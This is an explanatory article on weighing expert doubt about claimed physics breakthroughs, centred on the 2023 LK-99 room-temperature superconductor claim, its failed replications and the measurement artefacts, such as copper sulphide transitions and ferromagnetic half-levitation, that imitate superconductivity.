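# Weighing expert doubt against technological enthusiasm when someone claims a physics breakthrough

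## What a room-temperature superconductor would be, and what was claimed for LK-99

News of a physics breakthrough often reaches the public before there is a replication, meaning that an independent group has made the material or repeated the experiment and found the claimed effect. For weeks or months, most specialists doubt the result while many people outside the field hope it is true. Deciding how much to believe during that time requires both physics and judgment about evidence. The search for a room-temperature superconductor is a good case to study because researchers have announced such materials many times over half a century. The most public case was LK-99, a grey-black lead compound that a South Korean team announced in July 2023. Forecasters bet on the outcome, laboratories in Asia, Europe and North America tried to make the material, and in under four weeks most specialists agreed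 that it was not a superconductor.

### The signs of superconductivity

A superconductor is a material that carries electric current with zero resistance and expels magnetic fields below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature, or Tc. Physicists give Tc in kelvin (K), counting up from absolute zero; room temperature is about 295 K. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury, which has a Tc of about 4 K. In an ordinary wire, moving electrons keep bouncing off atoms, which causes resistance. Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* compares the electrons to bumper cars. Below Tc, the electrons form pairs, called Cooper pairs, that move through the material without resistance.

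A superconductor has exactly zero electrical resistance, so a current started in a closed loop of it keeps flowing without a battery. But a laboratory can only show that the resistance has dropped below what its instruments can detect, and many ordinary changes in a material also lower its resistance. So specialists also want to see what the material does to a magnetic field.

The Meissner effect is the expulsion of a magnetic field from a material as it becomes superconducting. A material that was only a perfect conductor would keep any field already inside it. Physicists measure the effect using magnetic susceptibility, which is how strongly a material magnetises in an applied field. Susceptibility is negative for diamagnets, which magnetise against the field, and total expulsion corresponds to −1 on the SI scale. Graphite is also a diamagnet, but its susceptibility is less than a thousandth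 of that in magnitude.

Flux pinning explains the classroom demonstration in which a cold pellet floats above a magnet. In the superconductors that engineers use, a strong magnetic field can enter as thin threads, and defects in the crystal hold the threads in place. This locks the pellet in position above or even below the magnet, and it springs back when pushed in any direction. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) at the University of Houston regard this kind of levitation, which does not depend on direction, as the best evidence for superconductivity. They note that a thin graphite disc can also float, but stably only above a specially arranged set of magnets.

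Superconductivity can also be tested without currents or magnets by measuring specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given mass of material by one degree. The electrons' contribution to specific heat jumps at Tc because electron pairing is a phase transition. This jump is useful evidence because it comes from the bulk of the sample. A very thin path of another substance can carry the current in a resistance test, but it has little effect on the heat capacity of the whole pellet.

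Luo (2025), in *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, asks for zero electrical resistance, close to 100% expulsion of the magnetic field and a jump in the electrons' heat capacity. Luo grants that researchers may not be able to establish all three at once, but does not accept a partial drop in resistance, or a diamagnetic signal from less than 1% of the sample's volume, as evidence on its own. Specialists want several signs together because ordinary effects can mimic each one, but a single ordinary effect seldom produces them all at full strength. By Luo's count, laboratories have reported dozens of room-temperature superconductors in the past fifty years that nobody else could reproduce. Physicists call these unidentified superconducting objects, or USOs.

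### The temperature records

The record temperature for superconductivity at ambient (ordinary atmospheric) pressure is 151 K. It was set in Hg-1223, a mercury-based copper oxide (a "cuprate") that had also held the previous record of 133 K since 1993. To reach 151 K, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026, *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*) compressed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across between diamond tips, at 10 to 30 gigapascals (GPa; one GPa is about 10,000 atmospheres). They then released the pressure quickly while the crystals were at 4.2 K, and part of the change that the pressure had caused remained.

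These runs gave values between 147 and 151 K, measured at the onset of superconductivity, where the resistance starts to fall steeply. The improved state is fragile. Warming one sample to room temperature lowered its Tc from 147 K to 143 K. In another sample, the team saw a drop in resistance at 172 K but could not reproduce it, so they described it as unresolved and left it out of the claimed record.

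Materials under high pressure can superconduct at much higher temperatures. Lanthanum decahydride, a hydrogen-rich compound, superconducts at about 250 K (−23 °C) under roughly 150 GPa, though some accounts put the pressure as high as 190 GPa. Physicists have argued hotly over the evidence for hydrides like this one. Rini's *Superconductivity Experts Speak Up for Hydride Research* describes an independent analysis that found the effect is probably real.

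A claim of a higher Tc has not yet been independently confirmed. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, reported a Tc of up to 298 K in a lanthanum-scandium hydride at about 260 GPa. They measured zero resistance and showed that a magnetic field lowers the Tc, as expected for a superconductor. They have not shown the Meissner effect, because samples 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across give very weak magnetic signals. Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, commenting as an outsider in Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*, thought the data strongly suggested superconductivity but was less sure that the team had identified the compound responsible.

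| Material | Year | Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1911 | 4.2 K | ambient |
| YBCO, a cuprate | 1987 | 93 K | ambient |
| Hg-1223 | 1993 | 133 K | ambient |
| Hg-1223 under pressure | 1994 | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| Hydrogen sulphide (H3S) | 2015 | 203 K | about 150 GPa |
| Lanthanum decahydride | 2019 | about 250 K | 150–190 GPa |
| LK-99 (false claim) | 2023 | 400 K | ambient |
| Lanthanum-scandium hydride (unconfirmed claim) | 2025 | 298 K | about 260 GPa |
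| Hg-1223 after pressure quench | 2026 | 151 K | ambient |

The critical temperature claimed for LK-99 was three times the ambient-pressure record of its day, but no law of physics ruled it out. In *The path to room-temperature superconductivity*, Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues (2026) find no physical reason why superconductivity cannot exist at room temperature, and they cite theoretical work that puts the ceiling near 1,000 K. They have an interest in being optimistic, because an investment company's research fund sponsored the paper and they declare related patent filings. Specialists could doubt LK-99 without thinking such a material impossible, because they could judge it by the record of earlier claims and by its own data.

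### What such a material would change

Many of today's superconductors are used in magnets, including those in about 40,000 MRI scanners and in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, and they need deep cooling. A superconductor that worked at room temperature could make scanners cheaper and carry power across a grid without loss. Other commonly cited uses are levitating trains and commercial fusion reactors. Besides a high Tc, these uses require a high critical current density (the most current a given cross-section can carry before superconductivity breaks down) and a high upper critical field (the strongest magnetic field in which the material still superconducts). Luo warns that both might be so low in a room-temperature superconductor that it would be useless for power lines or strong magnets.

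Existing materials support this. Engineers widely use niobium-titanium wire, whose Tc is below 10 K, while the record-holding Hg-1223 is toxic, sensitive to air and hard to make. Gayoung Lee (2026) explains in *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* that quantum computers would probably gain little from a room-temperature superconductor, because their qubits need temperatures near absolute zero for other reasons, chiefly to keep noise down. In the same article, Hanyu Liu, who co-authored the 298 K claim, considers it unlikely that a room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor will reach consumer electronics in the next 10 to 15 years.

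### LK-99, July to August 2023

Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim began studying LK-99 at Korea University in 1999, and its name combines their initials with the year. In 2008 they helped found a company in Seoul, the Quantum Energy Research Centre, or Q-Centre. According to Lee, *Nature* rejected an early paper in 2020. A Korean-language journal accepted another in April 2023, but few people read it at the time.

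On 22 July 2023, Young-Wan Kwon, the company's former chief technology officer, posted a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. In *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor*, Lee, Kim and Kwon (2023) announced a Tc of at least 400 K, hotter than boiling water. They wrote that their measurements, including zero resistance and the Meissner effect, "proved" the superconductivity. About two hours later Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, posted a second preprint. It repeated many of the same claims and described the synthesis in more detail, but its six authors did not include Kwon.

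Readers online soon pointed out that at most three people can share a Nobel Prize. On 26 July Hyun-Tak Kim told *New Scientist* that the three-author paper contained "many defects" and that Kwon had posted it without his permission. Two days later Kwon presented the work at a symposium at Korea University, while Lee told the Yonhap news agency that Kwon had left Q-Centre four months earlier. The quarrel helps explain why the papers looked hasty, but we can learn very little about the material from it, because people fight over credit for real discoveries as well as mistaken ones.

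Habamahoro and colleagues later listed five pieces of evidence offered for superconductivity in LK-99: a levitation video, a large diamagnetic susceptibility, a magnetic transition near 400 K, a sharp fall in resistance at about the same temperature, and abrupt changes in voltage as the current rose. Hyun-Tak Kim posted the video on 25 July. It shows a piece of LK-99 tilting up over a magnet while its heavier end stays on the magnet. No liquid nitrogen is visible.

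By 27 July, specialists had raised several doubts. Harris (2023), in *Have scientists in Korea discovered the first room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?*, quoted Richard Greene of the University of Maryland, who has worked on superconductors since the 1970s. Greene found the video impressive at first glance, but said the sample was strongly diamagnetic in its normal state and might float for that reason alone.

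Douglas Natelson of Rice University noticed that the two preprints seemed to plot the same magnetic data on vertical scales that differed by a factor of about 7,000. Using the smaller scale, he calculated a susceptibility of −0.022, about 36 times that of graphite. He called that exciting if accurate, though it is only about 2% of the value for a material that expels a magnetic field completely. The larger scale gave a value that no material can have. James Hamlin of the University of Florida told Scientific American that the magnetic data did not look much like what he had seen in such measurements. Nigel Hussey, at Bristol, said the result would be a sensational breakthrough if another group reproduced it, but he wanted to wait for that to happen.

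The first replication attempt came quickly, because the recipe needs powders, a good deal of grinding and a furnace, and takes about four days. Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), a group in New Delhi, posted it on 31 July as *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*. They began hopefully, writing that "copper has done the magic once again", but reported that their sample showed no bulk superconductivity at room temperature. The same day, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published a calculation of the material's electronic structure, which had a feature that might favour superconductivity. Other theorists accepted the calculation, but several doubted that it was compatible with superconductivity in the structure the Korean team had described.

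Meanwhile, excitement was still growing online. The Conversation's *Viral room temperature superconductor claims spark excitement and skepticism* described "wild enthusiasm". On 1 August a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China uploaded a video of a speck of LK-99 partly levitating above a magnet. By the next day it was the most viewed video on the Chinese site Bilibili, and prices on one prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, briefly implied a 60% chance of a successful replication. Some Korean and Chinese technology shares rose sharply, then fell on 8 August.

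On 2 August the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics set up a committee to examine the claim. It judged that the two preprints and the videos did not support the claim. When the committee asked for a good sample, the LK-99 team said it would provide one only after a journal had finished reviewing its paper. In Manchester, Timokhin, Chen and colleagues saw no sign of superconductivity in the samples they made (*Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, 2023). A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals and reported on 11 August that they were insulators. By the middle of the month more than fifteen laboratories had looked for superconductivity without finding it. One group, at Southeast University in China, had reported very low resistance in a flake.

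On 16 August, 25 days after the first preprint, *Nature* reported the consensus that LK-99 was not a superconductor. Its 24 August print edition ran the story as *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023). The University of Illinois (2023), whose chemist Prashant Jain helped solve the puzzle, quoted the journal as saying that many specialists were confident of this after "dozens of replication efforts".

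Habamahoro and colleagues took longer and published in November. They followed the Korean recipe, reproduced the odd electrical and magnetic readings, and traced those readings to an impurity. They did not reproduce the levitation. Their senior colleague Ching-Wu Chu had co-discovered YBCO in 1987, and his laboratory later set the 151 K record. Some of the most thorough work against LK-99 came from people who had spent decades trying to raise the critical temperature.

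### Three questions about one claim

Four terms help describe how much a story like this should have changed anyone's beliefs. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. A base rate is the share of similar past claims that turned out to be true. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely will happen.

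All four bear on whether LK-99 was a superconductor. In the summer of 2023, people often argued about that question together with whether the claim was worth testing and whether the material would change the world. But the benefits of a room-temperature superconductor, such as cheap power lines, have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

The potential value of a breakthrough does affect whether to test the claim. A test is worth running when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *V* is the value of finding out that it is, and *C* is the cost of the test. If *p* is 1 in 100, *V* must be more than 100 times *C*. Testing LK-99 took some powder and a few days of furnace time, so the rush to make it was poor evidence that the people making it believed in it. A test of the 298 K hydride is much harder to justify. Its makers told Physics World that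 they worked for more than a year and damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds, so another laboratory would need a higher *p* or a larger *V* before trying to make it.

Even if LK-99 were a room-temperature superconductor, its practical value would depend on how much current it could carry, how strong a magnetic field it could withstand, and how much it would cost to make into wire. Seeing a flake of it float doesn't answer any of these questions. In July 2023, a physicist could consistently have given the claim a one in a hundred chance of being true, started trying to replicate it immediately, and thought talk of levitating trains was premature.

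## How ordinary materials and faulty measurements imitate a superconductor

Specialists who doubted LK-99 in its first week could not yet say what was wrong with it, but they knew several ways that competent, honest people can get a superconductor's readings from an ordinary material. Most involve a mistaken assumption behind a measurement, such as that the current flows past the voltage contacts or that the sample is a single substance. Each case has a further test that a superconductor should pass and the imitation should fail.

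### How four contacts can give a false zero

If a laboratory measured a good conductor with only two wires, much of the resistance it recorded would come from the wires and their contacts with the sample. Physicists therefore use four wires. Two carry a current *I* through the sample, and the other two measure the voltage *V* between two points on it. The resistance between those points is *R* = *V*/*I*. Hardly any current flows in the voltage wires, so their resistance makes almost no difference.

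Measuring resistance with separate current and voltage contacts works only if the current passes through the part of the sample between the voltage contacts. In a mixture of a metal and an insulator, the current may bypass that part. A thread of metal can join the two current contacts while the material around the voltage contacts turns insulating as it cools. The current keeps flowing along the thread but the voltage contacts detect no voltage, so the instrument divides zero voltage by an ordinary current and displays zero resistance.

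Gu, Yuan and Ren (2025), in *"Zero resistance" when metals mixed with insulators*, report this fault from their own work at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, where they were looking for superconductivity in a germanium-doped compound of gallium, niobium and selenium. The resistance of one sample fell sharply at 72 K and reached about 10⁻⁵ ohm, close to the limit of their instrument. The effect was still there months later, and every contact looked sound when they took the sample out. They grew suspicious because some other samples settled at a negative resistance, which makes no sense for a material with no power source of its own. They then used three channels of the instrument to separately measure the three stretches between neighbouring contacts. At low temperatures, current still flowed between the outer contacts, but none reached the voltage contacts.

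The same laboratory later reported that this happened in 3% of the samples it made (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases*). That is rare enough to look like a discovery, but a team that makes a hundred samples should expect to see it in about three. A magnetic field also shifted the false transition, and researchers often cite such a shift as evidence of superconductivity. But the direction of the shift varied from sample to sample, and curves taken in different fields sometimes crossed.

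A two-contact measurement can also expose the fault. Urazhdin (2019), a physicist at Emory University, used one to question a claim of room-temperature superconductivity in gold and silver nanoparticles. In one of the team's graphs, the four-contact resistance fell to zero just as the two-contact resistance jumped. If the sample had become a superconductor, the two-contact resistance should have fallen to that of the wires and contacts alone. The rise suggests that conducting paths inside the sample were breaking. Urazhdin granted that broken paths did not easily explain the diamagnetism the team had reported at the same temperature.

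Yuan and colleagues suspect the same fault behind several other claims and, more controversially, behind superconductivity in high-pressure hydrides. Hydride samples are mixtures too, and in one set of seven measurements on lanthanum hydride, six settled at a negative resistance. But Yuan and colleagues are arguing from resemblance, since they have not run their three-channel test on a hydride. Gu and colleagues accept that hydride superconductivity could still be real and acknowledge that fifteen prominent physicists concluded in 2024 that it is.

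### Low resistance that is not zero

Even with good contacts, a reading of zero may only mean that the resistance is too small for the instrument to detect. If the smallest voltage it can detect is 10⁻⁸ volts and the current is a thousandth of an ampere, any resistance under 10⁻⁵ ohm looks like zero. The resistance of some ordinary metals can be lower than that. Yuan and colleagues mention millimetre-sized pieces of pure noble metal with a resistivity under 10⁻⁹ ohm-metres. Resistance is resistivity times length divided by cross-sectional area, so a one-millimetre cube of such a metal has a resistance of less than 10⁻⁶ ohm.

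The scale of a graph can hide the same problem. Nadya Mason, a physicist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that the graphs in the LK-99 preprints showed "zero" on a scale too coarse to distinguish a superconductor from a very good conductor. Nature reported that the resistivity fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres at 104.8 °C, the temperature the Korean team had singled out. The lower value is still roughly a thousand times that of copper at room temperature.

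The Southeast University group had reported very low resistance, the most encouraging electrical result from any replication attempt, but soon explained it without superconductivity. In *Current percolation model for the special resistivity behavior observed in Cu-doped Apatite*, Hou, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured different regions of one sample and got four different resistance curves. One region behaved like a semiconductor. In the second, resistance dropped below the instrument's limit at about 110 K. In the third, it fell abruptly at about 250 K. In the fourth, it declined steadily, then showed a small step at 7.1 K, the critical temperature of ordinary lead.

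Electron microscopy revealed islands of metal in the sample, and one spot was 92% copper. Hou and colleagues proposed that the islands join up as the sample contracts on cooling, so that most of the current runs through a metal channel and very little passes near the voltage contacts. Yuan and colleagues doubt that metal particles would move together in a cold solid, and instead propose that the voltage contacts become isolated. Neither explanation requires a superconductor, and Hou and colleagues found no Meissner effect.

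### Copper sulphide and the LK-99 resistance drop

Copper and lead islands could not account for the sudden drop well above room temperature in the original Korean data. An impurity, copper sulphide (Cu2S), explained it. The recipe for LK-99 combines lanarkite, a compound of lead, sulphur and oxygen, with copper phosphide. For every part of copper-doped lead apatite the reaction makes, it leaves 17 parts of copper, as Nature reported. Some of that copper combines with sulphur to form copper sulphide, which the Korean team knew was in their samples.

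Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature of 104.8 °C as soon as he saw it. In *Phase transition of copper (I) sulfide and its implication for purported superconductivity* (2023), he pointed out that copper sulphide has a known phase transition at 104 °C (about 377 K). When the compound is heated past that temperature, its resistance changes sharply as its atoms go from an ordered arrangement to a superionic state, in which the copper ions move through the solid almost as they would through a liquid.

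In Beijing, Zhu, Wu and colleagues pressed commercial copper sulphide powder into a pellet and measured its resistivity as it cooled (*First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S*, 2023). The resistivity fell from 13.7 ohm-centimetres at 385.6 K to 0.006 at 381.5 K, a drop by a factor of more than 2,000 within about four degrees. On a graph with a linear scale, the lower value would look like zero.

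Researchers made two batches of LK-99, one with about 5% copper sulphide and one with about 70%. Both showed an abrupt change in resistivity near 370 K, but in neither did the resistivity fall to zero. In the batch with more copper sulphide, the magnetic susceptibility also shifted at 375 K, so a single impurity could produce both an electrical and a magnetic sign of superconductivity at almost the same temperature. To an outsider, these would look like two independent pieces of evidence.

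Measuring the sample as it warms, as well as when it cools, distinguishes this kind of transition from superconductivity. Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure in a first-order transition, like the melting of ice, and such transitions tend to happen at different temperatures during cooling and warming. Zhu and colleagues found a gap of 13.1 K between the two curves. Without a magnetic field, a superconductor goes through a second-order transition, which has no such gap. Zhu's team recommended that the Korean team repeat its resistance measurements during both cooling and warming.

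A specific heat test would have needed the same care. Chris Grovenor, who directs the Centre for Applied Superconductivity at Oxford, pointed out to The Verge that the Korean team had not looked for the jump in specific heat. But *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023), summarising Jain's argument, notes that copper sulphide has a sharp feature in its heat capacity at the same transition. A sample containing a lot of copper sulphide could therefore have shown an anomaly at about the right temperature. To distinguish this from a superconducting transition, a laboratory would have to check for latent heat, the heat that a first-order transition absorbs without a rise in temperature.

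Habamahoro and colleagues in Houston made the cleanest comparison. They prepared samples containing copper sulphide by following the Korean recipe closely, and one without it by making lead apatite first and then mixing in copper. One of the samples with copper sulphide reproduced the resistance drop, the magnetic transition and the voltage jumps, as did a pellet of pure copper sulphide. The sample without copper sulphide showed none of these and had a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres. However, the resistance of another sample containing copper sulphide changed in the opposite direction over the same temperature range. The group could only suggest that differences in preparation were responsible.

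Habamahoro and colleagues also explained why the voltage jumped as the current increased. The Korean team had taken the jump to be the point at which too much current destroys superconductivity. Habamahoro's group put a thermometer on the sample and found that the current was heating it. The resistance rose rapidly when the thermometer read about 328 K. Because the thermometer lagged behind the hotter sample, they concluded that the current had warmed the copper sulphide past its transition.

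*Electromagnetic properties of copper doped lead apatite Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023) reports a resistance change near 380 K in a sample with only about 1.5% copper sulphide. The team doubted that so minor an impurity could fully account for the LK-99 data. Yet the change came with a pronounced gap between warming and cooling, as it would in copper sulphide, and the sample's other electrical and magnetic data contradicted superconductivity. Researchers disagree about how much of the odd behaviour copper sulphide explains, but nobody in the disagreement found a superconductor.

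### What pure crystals did

Another approach was to avoid the impurities altogether. *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (Puphal, Akbar and colleagues, 2023) describes crystals grown at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart from phosphate ingredients that contained no sulphur, so that no copper sulphide could form. The researchers melted a small zone between two rods and moved it along at a millimetre an hour. The crystals were transparent, with a purple-brown tint.

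Transparency suggests an insulator, but a few known superconductors are transparent, so the group measured the resistance anyway, using four contacts. At room temperature it was above several million ohms. Magnetic susceptibility measurements from 2 K up to 800 K, twice the claimed Tc, showed no sign of a superconducting transition. At room temperature the susceptibility was about −0.000145, far from the −1 of a superconductor and similar to that of bismuth, an ordinary diamagnetic metal.

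These crystals are strong evidence about copper-doped lead apatite, but weaker evidence about the Korean samples, because those were mixtures. The copper in the crystals was also unevenly distributed. Ross Colman of Charles University in Prague, who took part in a replication attempt, kept "a spark of hope" that some very specific impurity in the Korean samples might superconduct. He added that nobody can reproduce a property found in only one grain of a batch weighing several grams (Harris, 2023, *'Room-temperature superconductor' LK-99 fails replication tests*).

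That possibility is hard to refute, but raising it is a retreat from the original claim, which was about a material with a specific formula and recipe. The signs offered as evidence for that claim appeared wherever copper sulphide was present. Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University, told Harris that with a simple alternative explanation available, there was no longer a reason to consider the extraordinary one. He described the Korean team as "competent scientists who believed they were right".

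### Why a flake can stand up on a magnet

The levitation videos persuaded more people than any graph, and copper sulphide does not explain them. In *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples*, Guo, Li and Jia (2023), working at Peking University, looked for another cause. They broke up their LK-99, laid the pieces on waxed paper and brought a strong magnet up from below. The large pieces did not move. A few small ones shook, and one or two thin flakes stood up on edge, much as the Korean sample had tilted up in the video.

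The measured pieces contained a little soft ferromagnetic material, which, like iron, magnetises easily in the direction of an applied field and is attracted to a magnet. A ferromagnetic flake magnetises most easily along its length, so it tends to turn upright in a vertical field, just as iron filings stand on end on the pole of a magnet. One edge of the flake stays on the surface because the field twists the flake without lifting it.

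In a weak field of 10 oersted (Oe), about twenty times the Earth's, the half-levitating flake at first looked diamagnetic, as the Korean team had reported of their samples. But above about 1,000 Oe, the field strength at the magnet's surface, the flake's ferromagnetism dominated. When Guo and colleagues slid the magnet sideways under the paper, the flake followed in small jerks, which they took as proof of a net attraction. This test alone would not rule out flux pinning, but a pinned superconductor could also hang beneath the magnet without touching it.

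Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Ferromagnetic and insulating behavior in both half magnetic levitation and non-levitation LK-99* (2023) describes samples that half-levitated, stayed ferromagnetic at 400 K and were electrical insulators. According to *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023), diamagnetic pieces can half-levitate as well as ferromagnetic ones, so the effect does not show which kind of magnetism is present. Guo and colleagues could not identify the ferromagnetic substance in their flakes. Ferromagnetism probably explains the Korean video, but no outside laboratory had the sample it shows, and nobody has demonstrated ferromagnetism in that sample.

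### Magnetic readings of the wrong size or sign

Laboratories measure weak magnetism with a SQUID magnetometer, an instrument that moves a sample through a set of coils and calculates its magnetic moment *m* from the signal. The susceptibility is *m* divided by the sample's volume and by the applied field *H*. An error in any of these quantities makes the susceptibility wrong, as does confusing two systems of units. Complete expulsion of the magnetic field gives a susceptibility of −1 in SI units, but −1/4π, or about −0.08, in the older system that many laboratories still use.

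Habamahoro and colleagues, like Natelson before them, found the susceptibility reported for LK-99 impossibly large. Nobody has established where that error came from. An error that produces an impossible value is easy to detect, but a smaller error of the same kind would have produced a believable number.

The field applied to a sample can differ from the field the magnetometer displays. *Sensitive SQUID magnetometry for studying nano-magnetism* (2011) explains that the magnetometer has no field sensor and calculates the displayed field from the current in its magnet. The magnet is a superconducting coil that can trap some field from earlier use. If a user sets the field to +10 Oe while the coil has trapped −15 Oe, the real field is −5 Oe. An ordinary paramagnetic sample then magnetises in the negative direction, and the computer records it as a diamagnet. *SQUID magnetometry of superconducting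 samples* describes the opposite error, in which an uneven field can lead the software to report a positive moment for a genuine superconductor, with a raw signal that looks almost normal.

The half-levitating flake at Peking University shows how unreliable the measured sign of a magnetic moment can be. At a setting of 10 Oe, the moment was first negative, then positive after the team had swept the magnet through higher fields. When they took the flake out, turned it by 180 degrees and remeasured it, the moment was negative again. The team partly attributed this to the difficulty of finding the centre of such a tiny signal.

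Small samples are also easier to misread. Normal handling can add a false signal of about 10⁻⁴ emu, the usual unit of magnetic moment, according to *Sources of experimental errors in the observation of nanoscale magnetism* (2008). This hardly matters for a large piece of strongly magnetic material. But researchers usually divide the moment by the sample's mass, so the same contamination looks a hundred times stronger in a one-milligram sample than in a hundred-milligram one.

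To guard against this, laboratories measure the background and subtract it. In Stuttgart the raw reading for the largest crystal was −2.5 × 10⁻⁴ emu, and more than half of it was background. A background that large is tolerable when the result is thousands of times too small for a superconductor, since even a large error in the subtraction would not change the conclusion. It is much more worrying when the subtraction itself creates the evidence. Gu and colleagues complain that a researcher can get almost any curve they want by taking enough measurements, selecting among them and subtracting a background.

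A correct magnetic measurement can still mislead. In a common test, researchers cool a sample with no magnetic field, switch a field on and record the sample's magnetic moment as it warms. They then record the moment again while cooling the sample with the field on. In many superconductors, the two curves of moment against temperature separate below the critical temperature (Tc), because a sample that cools in a field traps some of it. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (Teknowijoyo, Napoletani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curves also separated in several relatives of LK-99, well below room temperature, in a way that at first resembled the Meissner effect.

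They then measured one sample in a magnetic field that alternated at different frequencies. The susceptibility peaked at about 27 K, and the peak moved up by about 2% for each tenfold increase in frequency. Some disordered superconductors show a shift of this size, so this result did not rule out superconductivity. But stronger steady fields moved the anomaly to higher temperatures, whereas a field should lower the Tc of a superconductor. They concluded that small magnetic clusters in the sample were freezing into random directions, as in a spin glass. The main source of the anomaly was covellite (CuS), a different copper sulphide from the one that caused the resistance drop. A pellet of pure covellite behaved similarly.

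### Griffin's calculation

For a few days in the summer of 2023, theory seemed to support the claim that LK-99 was a superconductor. Griffin (2023) used density functional theory in *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite*. This is a standard method for calculating how electrons arrange themselves in a crystal from the positions of its atoms. Electrons in a crystal can have only certain ranges of energy, called bands. In a flat band, an electron's energy hardly changes with its momentum, so many electron states lie at nearly the same energy and the forces between electrons matter more than their motion.

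Griffin found a pair of flat bands, at most 0.13 electronvolts (eV) wide, at the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. A formula from the standard theory of superconductivity shows why this looked promising:

*Tc* ∝ exp(−1 / |*U*|*ρ*)

Here |*U*| is the strength of the attraction that pairs electrons, and *ρ* is the number of states available at the Fermi level. A flat band makes *ρ* very large, so even a weak attraction could give a high Tc. Griffin described such bands as common in known families of high-temperature superconductors and called the results "tantalizing". She announced the paper online with a clip of Barack Obama dropping a microphone, and many readers took it as confirmation. She later wrote in a post quoted by The Verge that the paper "did *not* prove nor give evidence of superconductivity".

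The formula has two inputs, but the calculation supplied only *ρ* and did not establish that the electrons in LK-99 attract each other. This is the main reason such calculations are poor at distinguishing superconductors from other materials. According to *Ab initio Investigations on the Electronic Properties and Stability* (2023), flat bands can accompany superconductivity if the electrons attract one another, but ferromagnetism if they repel, and a completely flat band gives an ordinary paramagnet. Theorists at Princeton told Harris that the flat bands in LK-99 were of a localised kind that tends to produce magnetism.

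The result also depended on the copper's position. Lead apatite has two kinds of lead site, and the flat bands appeared only with copper on one of them. Griffin also calculated that copper was more stable on the other site by 1.08 eV, which she noted as a difficulty in making the material. X-ray measurements later showed copper on both kinds of site in roughly equal shares in the Stuttgart crystals, but the crystals were still insulators.

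Griffin's half-filled flat band also depended on the approximation used to calculate it. Swift and Lyons (2023), in *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"*, reproduced Griffin's bands at the US Naval Research Laboratory using the same level of theory. When they repeated the calculation with a more accurate method, the half-filled flat band split into a full band and an empty one about 0.9 eV above it, which would make the material an insulator. They added that extra charge carriers might still push the Fermi level into one of the bands, so their result did not rule out superconductivity.

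Both calculations started from the atomic structure that the Korean team had proposed, so they could show what such a material might do, but not whether anybody had made it. The measurements on pure crystals were more informative, because a piece of copper-doped lead apatite with a resistance of millions of ohms is not a superconductor, regardless of its calculated band structure.

### Signs, imitations and tests

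| Sign | Common imitations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero resistance | Voltage contacts isolated from the current; a metal path; a voltage below the instrument's limit | Measure each stretch between contacts, and the two-contact resistance; state the detection limit; see whether a current in a closed ring persists |
| Sharp drop in resistance | An impurity that changes structure, such as Cu2S | Compare cooling with warming; measure the impurity alone, and a sample without it |
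| Sudden voltage jump as the current rises | The current heats the sample past a phase transition | Track the sample's temperature; use short pulses of current |
| Transition that shifts in a magnetic field | Changing current paths in a mixture | Repeat in many fields and samples, looking for a steady fall in Tc |
| Half-levitation | A ferromagnetic flake standing on edge; ordinary diamagnetism | Check for attraction; measure the moment in strong fields; see whether the sample stays locked above and below a magnet |
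| Negative susceptibility | Ordinary diamagnetism; trapped field in the magnet; contamination; wrong units | Compare the size with −1; calibrate the field with a known sample; measure the empty holder |
| Different magnetic curves after cooling with and without a field | Spin glasses and ferromagnets | Use alternating fields at several frequencies, and stronger steady fields |
| Anomaly in specific heat | A structural transition in an impurity | Check for latent heat and for a gap between cooling and warming |
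| Flat bands in a calculation | Magnets and insulators with similar bands | Use more accurate methods; measure pure crystals |

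## How often such claims have turned out to be true

A specialist who knows these imitations still has to judge how likely the next claim is to be one of them. The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of earlier claims that held up, but it is hard to decide which earlier claims to count.

### Leprechauns and USOs

Doubtful sightings first became common with the cuprates. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at about 30 K in a copper oxide in 1986, and a year later groups in Alabama and Houston announced 93 K in a related one. According to Physics Today's *There's Still Some Resistance to Reports of Extra-High Tc Superconductors* (1994), "any number of experimenters" then found a sample or two that seemed to superconduct above 200 K. Typically the signs faded after a few cycles of cooling and warming, or never appeared in other samples made the same way. Most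 of the samples were mixtures, and nobody could say which ingredient was responsible.

Robert Dynes of the University of California, San Diego, called these sightings "leprechauns". Ching-Wu (Paul) Chu called them "unidentified superconducting objects", and that name stuck.

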